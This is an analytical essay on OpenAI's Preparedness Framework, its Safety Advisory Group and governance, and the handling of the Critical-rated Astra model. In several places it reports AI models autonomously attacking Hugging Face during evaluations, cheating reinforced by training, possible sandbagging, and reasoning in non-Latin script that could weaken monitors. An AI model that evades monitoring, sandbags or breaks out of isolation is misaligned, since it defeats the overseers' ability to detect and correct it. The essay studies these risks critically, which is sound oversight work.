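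The incident also reopened the argument about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly operated independently for days. This makes it much harder to claim that the models that came after GPT-5.3-Codex lack autonomy, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about that older, less capable model.

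Even a misalignment report for internal deployment might not have covered these evaluations. The framework requires misalignment safeguards at High for large-scale internal deployment, but it is unclear whether testing an unreleased model counts as deployment. The framework clearly requires safeguards during development only after a Critical finding. Some of the experts Nolan interviewed thought the models had reached that level.

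OpenAI has since widened its monitoring and now requires monitors that read a model's written reasoning during all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The framework mentions response times for monitoring but sets none.

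### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI also began to ask for evidence earlier. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment through smaller runs. The company was building in safeguards earlier in development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the idea of a safety case for the training process itself. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases alongside its safety reviews between stages.

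This goes beyond the usual purpose of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* ties to deploying a system in a given context. During training there is no finished system to argue about. The model changes from week to week, so evidence that it behaved well in the first week may be out of date by the fourth. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it found that some kinds of cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that training had reinforced them.

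A safety case for a training run might therefore claim that the model cannot cause severe harm outside the research environment at any point before the next review. Staff would need to forecast how capable the model could become by then and show that the environment's isolation would hold against a model that capable. They would also need to show that monitors cover the whole run and that someone would stop it in time. If the model improved faster than forecast, the safety case would no longer hold, and training would have to wait for a new one.

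OpenAI's November account of its current practice fits parts of this outline. Because OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, it depends more heavily on isolation and monitoring then. It believes frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break the isolation. Alignment and system-level controls become more important once staff or customers start using the model.

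OpenAI also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. Under the 2025 framework, staff can address a route to harm with a single claim, such as the claim that the model can't get out. OpenAI now asks at each stage whether the protections are sufficient in combination, which is a stricter and more sensible question.

Monitoring works best when the model writes down what it intends to do. For example, OpenAI says a model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if it states this in its reasoning. The company calls this property monitorability and now evaluates it during training and before deployment. In Apollo's tests, about 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones. This need not be an attempt to hide anything, but it suggests a reason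 to keep evaluating monitorability, because a monitor that has worked well on one model's reasoning may not work as well on the next model's.

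## How the two reports combine, and where judgment carries the argument

In each Tracked Category, the two reports together support the claim that a model is acceptable to release, either because it has crossed no threshold or because it has crossed one but its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. SAG has to accept this claim in all three categories. It might accept it for self-improvement because the model scored low, and for biology because the safeguards are strong.

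Since only one half of the claim has to be true, strong safeguards can make up for doubt about capability. OpenAI never established that GPT-5 was High in biology, and it didn't have to if the safeguards were good enough for a High model. But this means some harmless models get protections they don't need, which can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

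Reviewing safeguards carefully cannot correct a wrong "not High" finding, because a model with that finding never gets a Safeguards Report. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models are High and the tests catch 270 of them. If SAG wrongly accepts weak safeguards for a tenth of those 270, OpenAI releases 27 High models with inadequate safeguards and another 30 with no Safeguards Report. If the tests catch only 180, OpenAI releases 18 with inadequate safeguards and 120 with no report, so a perfect safeguards review would prevent only 18 of the 138 mistakes. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the 120 would still have OpenAI's ordinary refusals and monitoring. But with tests that miss this many High models, OpenAI would gain far more from better capability tests than from better safeguards reviews.

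### What the split gains

Separating the reports lets different people test capabilities and safeguards with methods suited to each. Virologists can study a version of the model that never refuses, without considering whether a monitor would have blocked its answers. Red-teamers can try to get past the refusals and the monitor without having to judge how useful the answers would be to a terrorist. The separation also prevents staff from presenting a refusal as a lack of ability, which the 2023 method allowed.

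Mistakes should also be easier to trace. If someone misuses a model, OpenAI can ask whether SAG underestimated the model's capabilities or the safeguards failed. Once OpenAI has built and tested safeguards for one High model, it can treat the next one as High without much new work, which may be part of the reason it has been willing to make precautionary findings.

### What falls between the reports

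A model just below High needs no Safeguards Report, though it may still be quite capable. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework sorts models into tiers and defines Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons in the same words as High. Its examples for Tier 1, the tier below, include giving step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting common failures without prompting.

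The required protection rises suddenly at the High threshold, even though the risk does not. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected model just below High would enable 8 of every 10,000 would-be attackers to succeed. A High model would enable 20 without safeguards, but its safeguards stop 95% of them, which leaves one. The model below the threshold, which needed no Safeguards Report, would then be eight times as dangerous.

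OpenAI had an example of how to avoid this. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which OpenAI cites as a parallel to its two reports, allowed deployment if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or had passed one and had the required safeguards in place. A model just short of a threshold met neither condition. "Sufficiently far" is also vague, but it creates a margin, which OpenAI left out when it adopted the reports.

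OpenAI has since narrowed the gap in practice. By December 2025, it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025). Under its governance framework, OpenAI also documents why it considers a covered model's risks acceptable, apparently whether or not the model has reached a new tier. The governance framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, covering single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

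Another weakness is that the Capabilities Report passes so little information to the Safeguards Report. The required safeguards depend on whether a model is High or Critical, and each level covers a wide range of capability. In biology, High runs from giving a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen to just short of helping an expert develop a new one. Critical has no upper limit. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws, helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. A successor ten times as effective would also be rated Critical.

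SAG sees both reports and can restore the missing detail. But neither report has to include the figure SAG most needs: how much the model helps attackers who have bypassed the safeguards. This can be less than the model's full ability, because some jailbreaks make its answers worse. Staff could measure this help by running the capability tests through a working jailbreak. This would revive a version of the test OpenAI dropped in 2025, with a serious attacker added.

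OpenAI has also discussed a finer scale. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The company suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models. A continuous score carries more information than two levels, but general intelligence is a poor guide to how much a model helps with a pathogen.

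Reusing an old Safeguards Report can hide gradual increases in capability. If each release is 15% more capable than the last on some suitable scale, staff may reasonably judge each model close enough to its predecessor to reuse the report, yet after five releases capability has doubled (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). They could avoid this by always comparing a new model with the one they wrote the report for.

A "not High" finding can similarly apply to other models. OpenAI says that models it distills or fine-tunes from a model below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. If SAG was wrong about the original model, it may also be wrong about all the models derived from it.

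The governance framework partly addresses this problem, because OpenAI now records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For its most capable models under EU law, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its published risk assessment. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could weaken both reports at once. Its low scores would support a "not High" finding. If OpenAI rated it High anyway, red-teamers who got past its refusals might receive only vague answers and report a harmless jailbreak, which would make the safeguards look better than they were. OpenAI's proposed remedies for sandbagging fit capability scores much better than red-team results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* works through a basic safety argument that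 covers both weapons capability and deceptive alignment, which makes it easier to ask how far a deceptive model would undermine the evidence about its capability.

An honest mistake about a model's capabilities can do similar damage by leaving the model without a safeguard. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

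### Five judgments that carry the argument

SAG and OpenAI's leadership have to rely on judgment at five main points: choosing the threat model, inferring from a proxy score whether a model has crossed a threshold, deciding what the threshold means, deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient, and deciding whether to accept the residual risk. Evidence could replace some of this judgment, but not all of it.

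No study can prove that a threat model includes every important route to harm. OpenAI could still estimate how many it has missed, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and checking how many animals turn up both times. If one team of experts lists 20 routes to severe harm, another team working separately lists 15, and 12 routes are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams have the same blind spots, so at least one team should come from outside the company.

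Evidence could replace much more of the judgment about what a score implies. Laboratory studies with novices are the most direct method, but they are slow. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it supported an extensive laboratory trial whose results remained ambiguous. Part of the problem was that more powerful models had become available by the time such studies finished.

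Late results still help calibrate the cheaper tests. If novices gained nothing from a model that scored 45% on a troubleshooting test but a lot from one that scored 60%, SAG would have good reason to set the indicative threshold between those scores.

A threshold's wording can be ambiguous in ways that more data can't resolve. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling the productivity of researchers. If progress also depends on computing power, doubling productivity may not double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

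The word "meaningful" in OpenAI's High threshold for biology causes the same kind of trouble. OpenAI's governance framework adds the example of a model that gives information similar to what someone would get by talking directly to an expert, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. That helps, though people could disagree about "similar". OpenAI could also publish worked cases before testing. For instance, it might decide that a model is High if it doubles the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous protocol. SAG would then have a result to check and less room to argue about what "meaningful" means.

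Red-teamers can measure how much effort it takes to beat the safeguards, but someone still has to judge how much is enough to call the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI could make that judgment more rigorous by setting the standard before the tests and getting a second opinion. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If these groups gave their verdicts before seeing SAG's, any disagreement would show where the evidence was weak.

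Even with perfect evidence, accepting residual risk would be a choice. People who agreed that a release carried a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of severe harm could still disagree about whether its benefits justified that risk. OpenAI would also receive much of the benefit, while most of the people at risk would have no say. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning that its risk is not unacceptable. That explanation needs a standard for acceptable risk. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, but it does not publish the level of risk it would accept. Setting a maximum in advance, ideally through a regulator, would at least stop the company from deciding what is acceptable after it has a model ready to sell.

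### The argument that the framework guarantees nothing

These judgments matter more if the framework doesn't bind OpenAI to act on the evidence, as Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They use affordance theory, a theory from psychology about what objects let people do. Their version distinguishes how strongly an object pushes someone towards an action. For example, a car that beeps until the driver puts on a seat belt "requests" that action, while a car that won't start until then "demands" it. An object can also encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action.

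The researchers applied these labels to passages of the April 2025 text that affect the chief executive, SAG and the board's safety committee. They also compared OpenAI's categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 types. They found that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of these types and demands evaluation of none. It encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability, and it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if other developers have done so.

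The finding about demands shows less than it seems to, because Coggins and colleagues count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they describe the framework as materially nothing more than a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy contains demands, and even a ban on every release would count only as a request that OpenAI stop. That the framework covers few risk types is also a weak objection to a policy about catastrophes, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests for bias, hallucinations and other problems separately.

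They are more accurate about "Medium", though "encourages" seems too strong because OpenAI's 2023 rules also allowed release at that level. The gap they identify just below High is a real problem.

The finding about the chief executive matters most to the combined argument. However bad the evidence in the two reports, the framework doesn't require OpenAI's leadership to hold a model back if it decides to accept the risk. The board can reverse that decision but doesn't have to. Coggins and colleagues doubt the board's independence, saying that the chief executive co-leads its safety committee. But they cite a 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which doesn't show who led it when they wrote in September 2025.

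The paper is about what the Preparedness Framework's text permits, so it can't show how OpenAI behaves. Under that text, OpenAI built and tested substantial safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. California's SB 53 has taken effect since the paper came out, but OpenAI has named its governance framework as the document the law requires, and describes the Preparedness Framework as sometimes going beyond the law. It is therefore unclear how far the law makes the Preparedness Framework's promises binding.

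### Why fixed cut-offs can mislead

The best defense of OpenAI's "holistic judgment" is that automatically rating a model High whenever it passed a set score would cause errors in both directions. Leaked questions could push a harmless model over the cut-off, and faulty test software could keep a dangerous one below it.

Anthropic's experience supports this defense, because a cut-off would have given a definite answer that the evidence didn't support. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and says it responded by putting the relevant safeguards in place as a precaution.

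This is a good reason to let SAG be more cautious than the scores suggest, but a much weaker reason to let it be less cautious, because a miss is much worse than a false alarm. OpenAI could keep most of the benefit of judgment by always letting SAG rate a model as more capable than its scores suggest, but requiring a completed Deep Dive and an independent opinion before SAG rates it as less capable. A leaked test would then delay a release by some weeks, which seems tolerable.

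OpenAI could also test SAG's judgment by having members write down, before each Deep Dive, how likely they think the model is to be High. If they said 10% on 20 occasions, about two of the models should turn out to be High. If the Deep Dives found six, SAG would have good reason to trust its impressions less.

### Anthropic's single risk report

Anthropic now puts the whole argument in one document. Under the February 2026 version of its policy, it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with some redactions. These reports explain how capabilities, threat models and mitigations fit together, and assess the overall risk. Anthropic describes its May 2025 Safeguards Report as an early version of the idea.

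This closes some of the gaps in OpenAI's process. A model just below a threshold still adds to the overall risk, so the report has to address it. Staff can also weigh safeguards against what the model can actually do. Regular publication limits how outdated an argument can get, although a lot can change in six months.

But a single report relies even more on judgment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's previous policy defined capability levels and the mitigations required to keep risk acceptable at each. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic defends the change by saying that no company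 could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic plans a stronger outside check on this judgment than OpenAI promised in 2025. In certain circumstances, expert reviewers will see a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publicly assess its reasoning. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots.

Thresholds still have the advantage of being easier for outsiders to check than an overall assessment of risk. Outsiders can ask whether OpenAI rated a model High and, if so, whether it described the safeguards. By November 2026, OpenAI was combining the two approaches. It still rated GPT-6 Cyber against a threshold, but it also assessed models and safeguards together in its stage-by-stage reviews.

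## Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group and what it can decide

SAG judges the evidence in both reports, but it cannot decide whether a model is released. OpenAI sets out who has that authority in Appendix B of the 2025 framework, a single page of rules on appointments and decisions.

### Appointments and powers

OpenAI Leadership, meaning chief executive Sam Altman or his designate, appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms. OpenAI says leadership may reappoint people to retain their knowledge and experience, while still bringing in "fresh and timely perspectives". The chair makes any final decisions that SAG needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

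Appendix B doesn't mention votes, a quorum or a minimum number of members. Suppose SAG has eight members, and seven think a model's safeguards are too weak. If the chair disagrees, the chair's view can go to leadership as SAG's recommendation. A chair would presumably hesitate to do this, and SAG has to give leadership its rationale. But OpenAI doesn't require the chair to pass on the other seven members' views.

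SAG can decide some questions, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it only advises on whether to release the model. It can also recommend longer-term investments that future models will need, and it reviews proposed changes to the framework.

OpenAI clarifies that leadership can make decisions without SAG's participation, so SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a release by withholding its advice. This rule makes sense in an emergency, when the company may have to withdraw a model within hours, although SAG also has a separate fast track for urgent reports. As written, the rule isn't limited to emergencies, so leadership could also skip SAG on an ordinary launch.

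### One recommendation, from report to board

Suppose staff submit a Safeguards Report on a model rated High in biology. SAG thinks the monitor misses too many dangerous answers and recommends a three-week delay while staff retrain it. The table shows what each party can do next under the 2025 framework.

| Who | What they can do | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Report the monitor's failure rate; raise a concern if they think the company is breaking the framework | No |
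| SAG | Recommend the delay, further tests or different terms of release | No |
| OpenAI Leadership | Accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without it | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Review the decision and require reports from leadership | Not by itself |
| Full board | Reverse the decision or order a different course | Yes |

The SSC's powers are less clear than the table suggests. When OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee, it said the committee would be able to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report from Tweakers. The 2025 framework explicitly gives only the board the power to reverse a decision. The committee may still be able to use that power on the board's behalf, but Appendix B doesn't mention this.

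The board has real power, but it may act too late. OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes", but leadership doesn't have to tell the committee that it has rejected SAG's advice, or wait for an answer before launching. If the board learned of the disagreement a week after launch, it could still withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, but not one like gpt-oss, whose weights people would already have downloaded. The committee also gets its reports from leadership, whose decision it may need to question, and the framework describes no direct route from SAG to the committee.

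The committee has at least become more independent of OpenAI's leadership. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it. He left that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Coggins and colleagues were therefore about a year out of date when they wrote that the chief executive co-led the committee. Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined in September 2026. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which says the committee's remit covers safety and security across all of OpenAI.

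In Fortune (2025), Nathan Calvin of Encode said he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Staff would help, because a committee without any has to rely largely on what leadership tells it. Calvin thought the committee's commitments could turn out to be "words on paper", but could also matter a great deal if board members took them seriously.

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework has a firmer rule that the company does not deploy a model without further mitigations if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who governs deployment, and there leadership decides whether to accept the residual risk. For the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks.

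### What outsiders know about SAG

OpenAI doesn't name SAG's members in the framework. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, responding to a press inquiry, said the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had led SAG for two months. She had been at OpenAI for five years, and the spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work". No full list of members or announcement of whether she still holds the post appears to be public.

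There also appears to be no public record of a SAG vote, a dissent by a member, or a recommendation that leadership rejected. Members may have disagreed, or leadership may have rejected SAG's advice, without OpenAI disclosing it. Outsiders see SAG's conclusions when OpenAI reports them in system cards, usually in a sentence or two. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but SAG's recommendation does not seem to be public.

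OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who read that SAG had recommended a delay, and then saw the model launch on time, would know that leadership had overruled it. They could then raise a concern under a company policy, and OpenAI says it will investigate reports that it has broken the framework.

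This right addresses a complaint that a former employee made to Obsolete, that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that even staff couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises. The right is only useful if employees know to ask, and OpenAI doesn't say how quickly it will reply, so a summary could arrive too late to be of much use to someone who wanted to prevent a launch.

### Keeping disruption low

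OpenAI instructs SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm," which is sensible when two remedies work equally well. If SAG can deal with a weak monitor by limiting the model to vetted customers for a month, it has no reason to stop the whole launch. Leadership may also stop listening to advisers who routinely ask for more than they need.

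The instruction is more troubling when nobody knows which remedy is enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quick patch has a 70% chance of fixing the monitor, while retraining it has a 95% chance but takes six weeks. A member who favors retraining has to explain why the patch wouldn't be enough, with little evidence either way. OpenAI does not also instruct SAG to choose the more protective option when in doubt.

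SAG can ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, which then becomes part of the analysis. OpenAI has in mind people who know the field where the harm would occur, such as biologists, and says they don't need to be experts in AI. Their opinions could help most with the vague parts of a threshold, such as whether a model's advice would be "meaningful" to a novice. But SAG decides whether to ask for an outside opinion, even when its members disagree, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish one. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI still says only that it "may" seek such opinions.

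### Time to test and people to do it

SAG's advice is limited by the evidence it receives in time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new framework, said that safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it wasn't very fair to say testing had been reduced.

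The two positions can be reconciled, because automated tests can be rigorous and still finish in days, while a rigorous laboratory study with novices takes longer. If the launch date is a week away, SAG can't ask for a Deep Dive without asking for a delay, and OpenAI wants SAG to keep that kind of disruption to a minimum. The framework sets no minimum time for testing or for SAG to read the reports, so the spokesperson didn't really answer the Financial Times by citing it.

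The people who produce the evidence have also changed often. Under the 2023 framework, a dedicated Preparedness team tested models and wrote reports for SAG and leadership, and the board could veto the resulting decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to another job in the company by April 2025. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had brought all safety governance under SAG and spread preparedness work across several teams.

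*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report, which the Financial Times did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

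Constantin points out that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. They mostly disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, says that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of self-improving AI. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left in July.

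Under this arrangement, a team that works only on cybersecurity may understand hacking tests better than a general team would. But work may suffer on risks that cross team boundaries, such as a model using its hacking ability to sabotage research on its own safeguards. If no team below SAG has the whole picture, SAG has to put it together from several sets of results. That would make SAG more important, but it would also make it harder for its members to notice what nobody has tested.

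OpenAI also moved the safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety staff a say much earlier in development. It probably does, and problems are easier to fix early. But the people who check the models now answer to the same executive as the people who build them, so SAG has more reason to seek a second opinion from outside that chain of command.

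### The dismissed employees' letter

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed SAG, the SSC and the Mission Advisory Council because these groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning. They also wanted it to protect open discussion with outside researchers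 and set clear rules for working with them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also claimed a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, without giving details, and denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

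The accounts conflict on what the researchers did and why OpenAI dismissed them. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of a press leak. They said Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident because the company had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes. Without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

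For SAG, the dismissals' effect on other staff may matter more than who was right. SAG needs people willing to put awkward observations into a report, and the framework relies on employees to report violations. If they are unsure which contacts or documents could get them fired, some will keep quiet, even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons. Wang made a similar point after the company replied. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes her warning that people who raised concerns could be next "without being told why".

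OpenAI included METR among the outside assessors it announced in November, so one fear in the letter did not come true. OpenAI could easily meet the request for clear rules, and doing so would help OpenAI too if its policies are as clear as it says.

### "May be reviewed"

Appendix B makes SAG responsible for reviewing the relevant reports for every deployment in scope. In November 2026, however, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC.

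The new sentence covers OpenAI's newer stage-by-stage reviews, while the 2025 duty mainly concerned releases and significant internal agents. Read on its own, the sentence makes SAG's review optional. But OpenAI could reasonably send SAG only some of the stage-by-stage reviews while still sending it every release. On that reading, "may" applies to the stage-by-stage reviews as a whole, and the 2025 duty still applies.

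There are other reasons not to assume that the duty has lapsed. A post about current practice doesn't amend the framework, and SAG is supposed to review proposed amendments. In May 2026 OpenAI was still citing Appendix B for its account of deployment governance. But the company promised in August to revise the framework, and the November wording would be a poor model for the new text because it says determinations "may" go to SAG, which means someone has to choose which ones do. If leadership made that choice, it could keep the hardest cases away from the group meant to examine them.

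### Advice from inside or review from outside

As an internal group, SAG has access that outsiders find hard to get. Its members can read unredacted reports, ask the person who ran a test why it crashed, and raise a problem while a model is still in training. They can also meet at short notice. Leaving the final decision to the chief executive makes it clear who is responsible if the decision turns out badly.

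SAG's weakness is its dependence on the leadership it advises. Leadership chooses SAG's members, decides each year whether to keep them, and can overrule or bypass them. Leadership also has commercial reasons to dislike delays. According to CNBC, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in 2024 that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that company-designed governance would not be enough to change this. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

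California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a stronger accusation in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI and blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had yet tested these allegations. The attack is also weak evidence about SAG's advice, because it happened during internal evaluations, which the 2025 framework did not clearly require SAG to review.

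Outside reviewers don't owe their positions to Altman, but they need the company's permission to see anything, and they may not know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help reviewers find their blind spots. An outside reviewer who can't talk freely to staff could easily know less than SAG does. Outside reviewers also can't stop a release unless the board or a regulator gives them that power.

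OpenAI could use both internal and external oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares several companies' policies, lists plans for both among their shared features. SAG could stay inside OpenAI and still be less dependent on leadership. The board could appoint its chair, and SAG could send its recommendations to the SSC and leadership at the same time. OpenAI could require leadership to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation and wait a few days for the SSC to respond. This would not delay releases that SAG supported.

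OpenAI could also publish yearly figures without revealing anything about its models. Along with the number of rejected recommendations, readers would need to know how often SAG had asked for a delay or stronger safeguards. Otherwise, if the company reported 40 reviews and no rejections, leadership might have followed every piece of unwelcome advice, or SAG might never have given any.

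## How the process handled Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026, when a new model called Astra did so well in cybersecurity tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI published enough about its decisions for outsiders to compare them with the 2025 framework, and then released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

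### The rule for Critical models

In the framework, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule is nearly the same in all three Tracked Categories. OpenAI must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

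The halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, which in theory it could do quickly. Only the second rule requires protections that work. OpenAI also wants additional safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so some of its duties begin before anyone has found that a model is Critical.

OpenAI didn't say who should write the Critical standard, whether the public would see it, or what counts as development. Further training of Astra clearly counts, but it is less clear whether testing Astra, using it to write code, or training its successor does.

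In April 2025, OpenAI had no standard for Critical models. Its appendix of suggested safeguards and its list of security controls cover only the High level. OpenAI explained that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. This plan was sensible, because a company that writes the standard when it already has the model will be tempted to write one that its existing safeguards meet.

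### From 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI first announced Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in that category.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | State of development |
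|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI pauses internal work with Astra that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It has preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical, and will revise the framework | Some Astra training and testing continues under the new controls; many workloads and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run are on hold |
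| 28 August | No announcement that day | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Some smaller experimental runs are still on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Monitoring covers all use of the model with tools, inside and outside the company |

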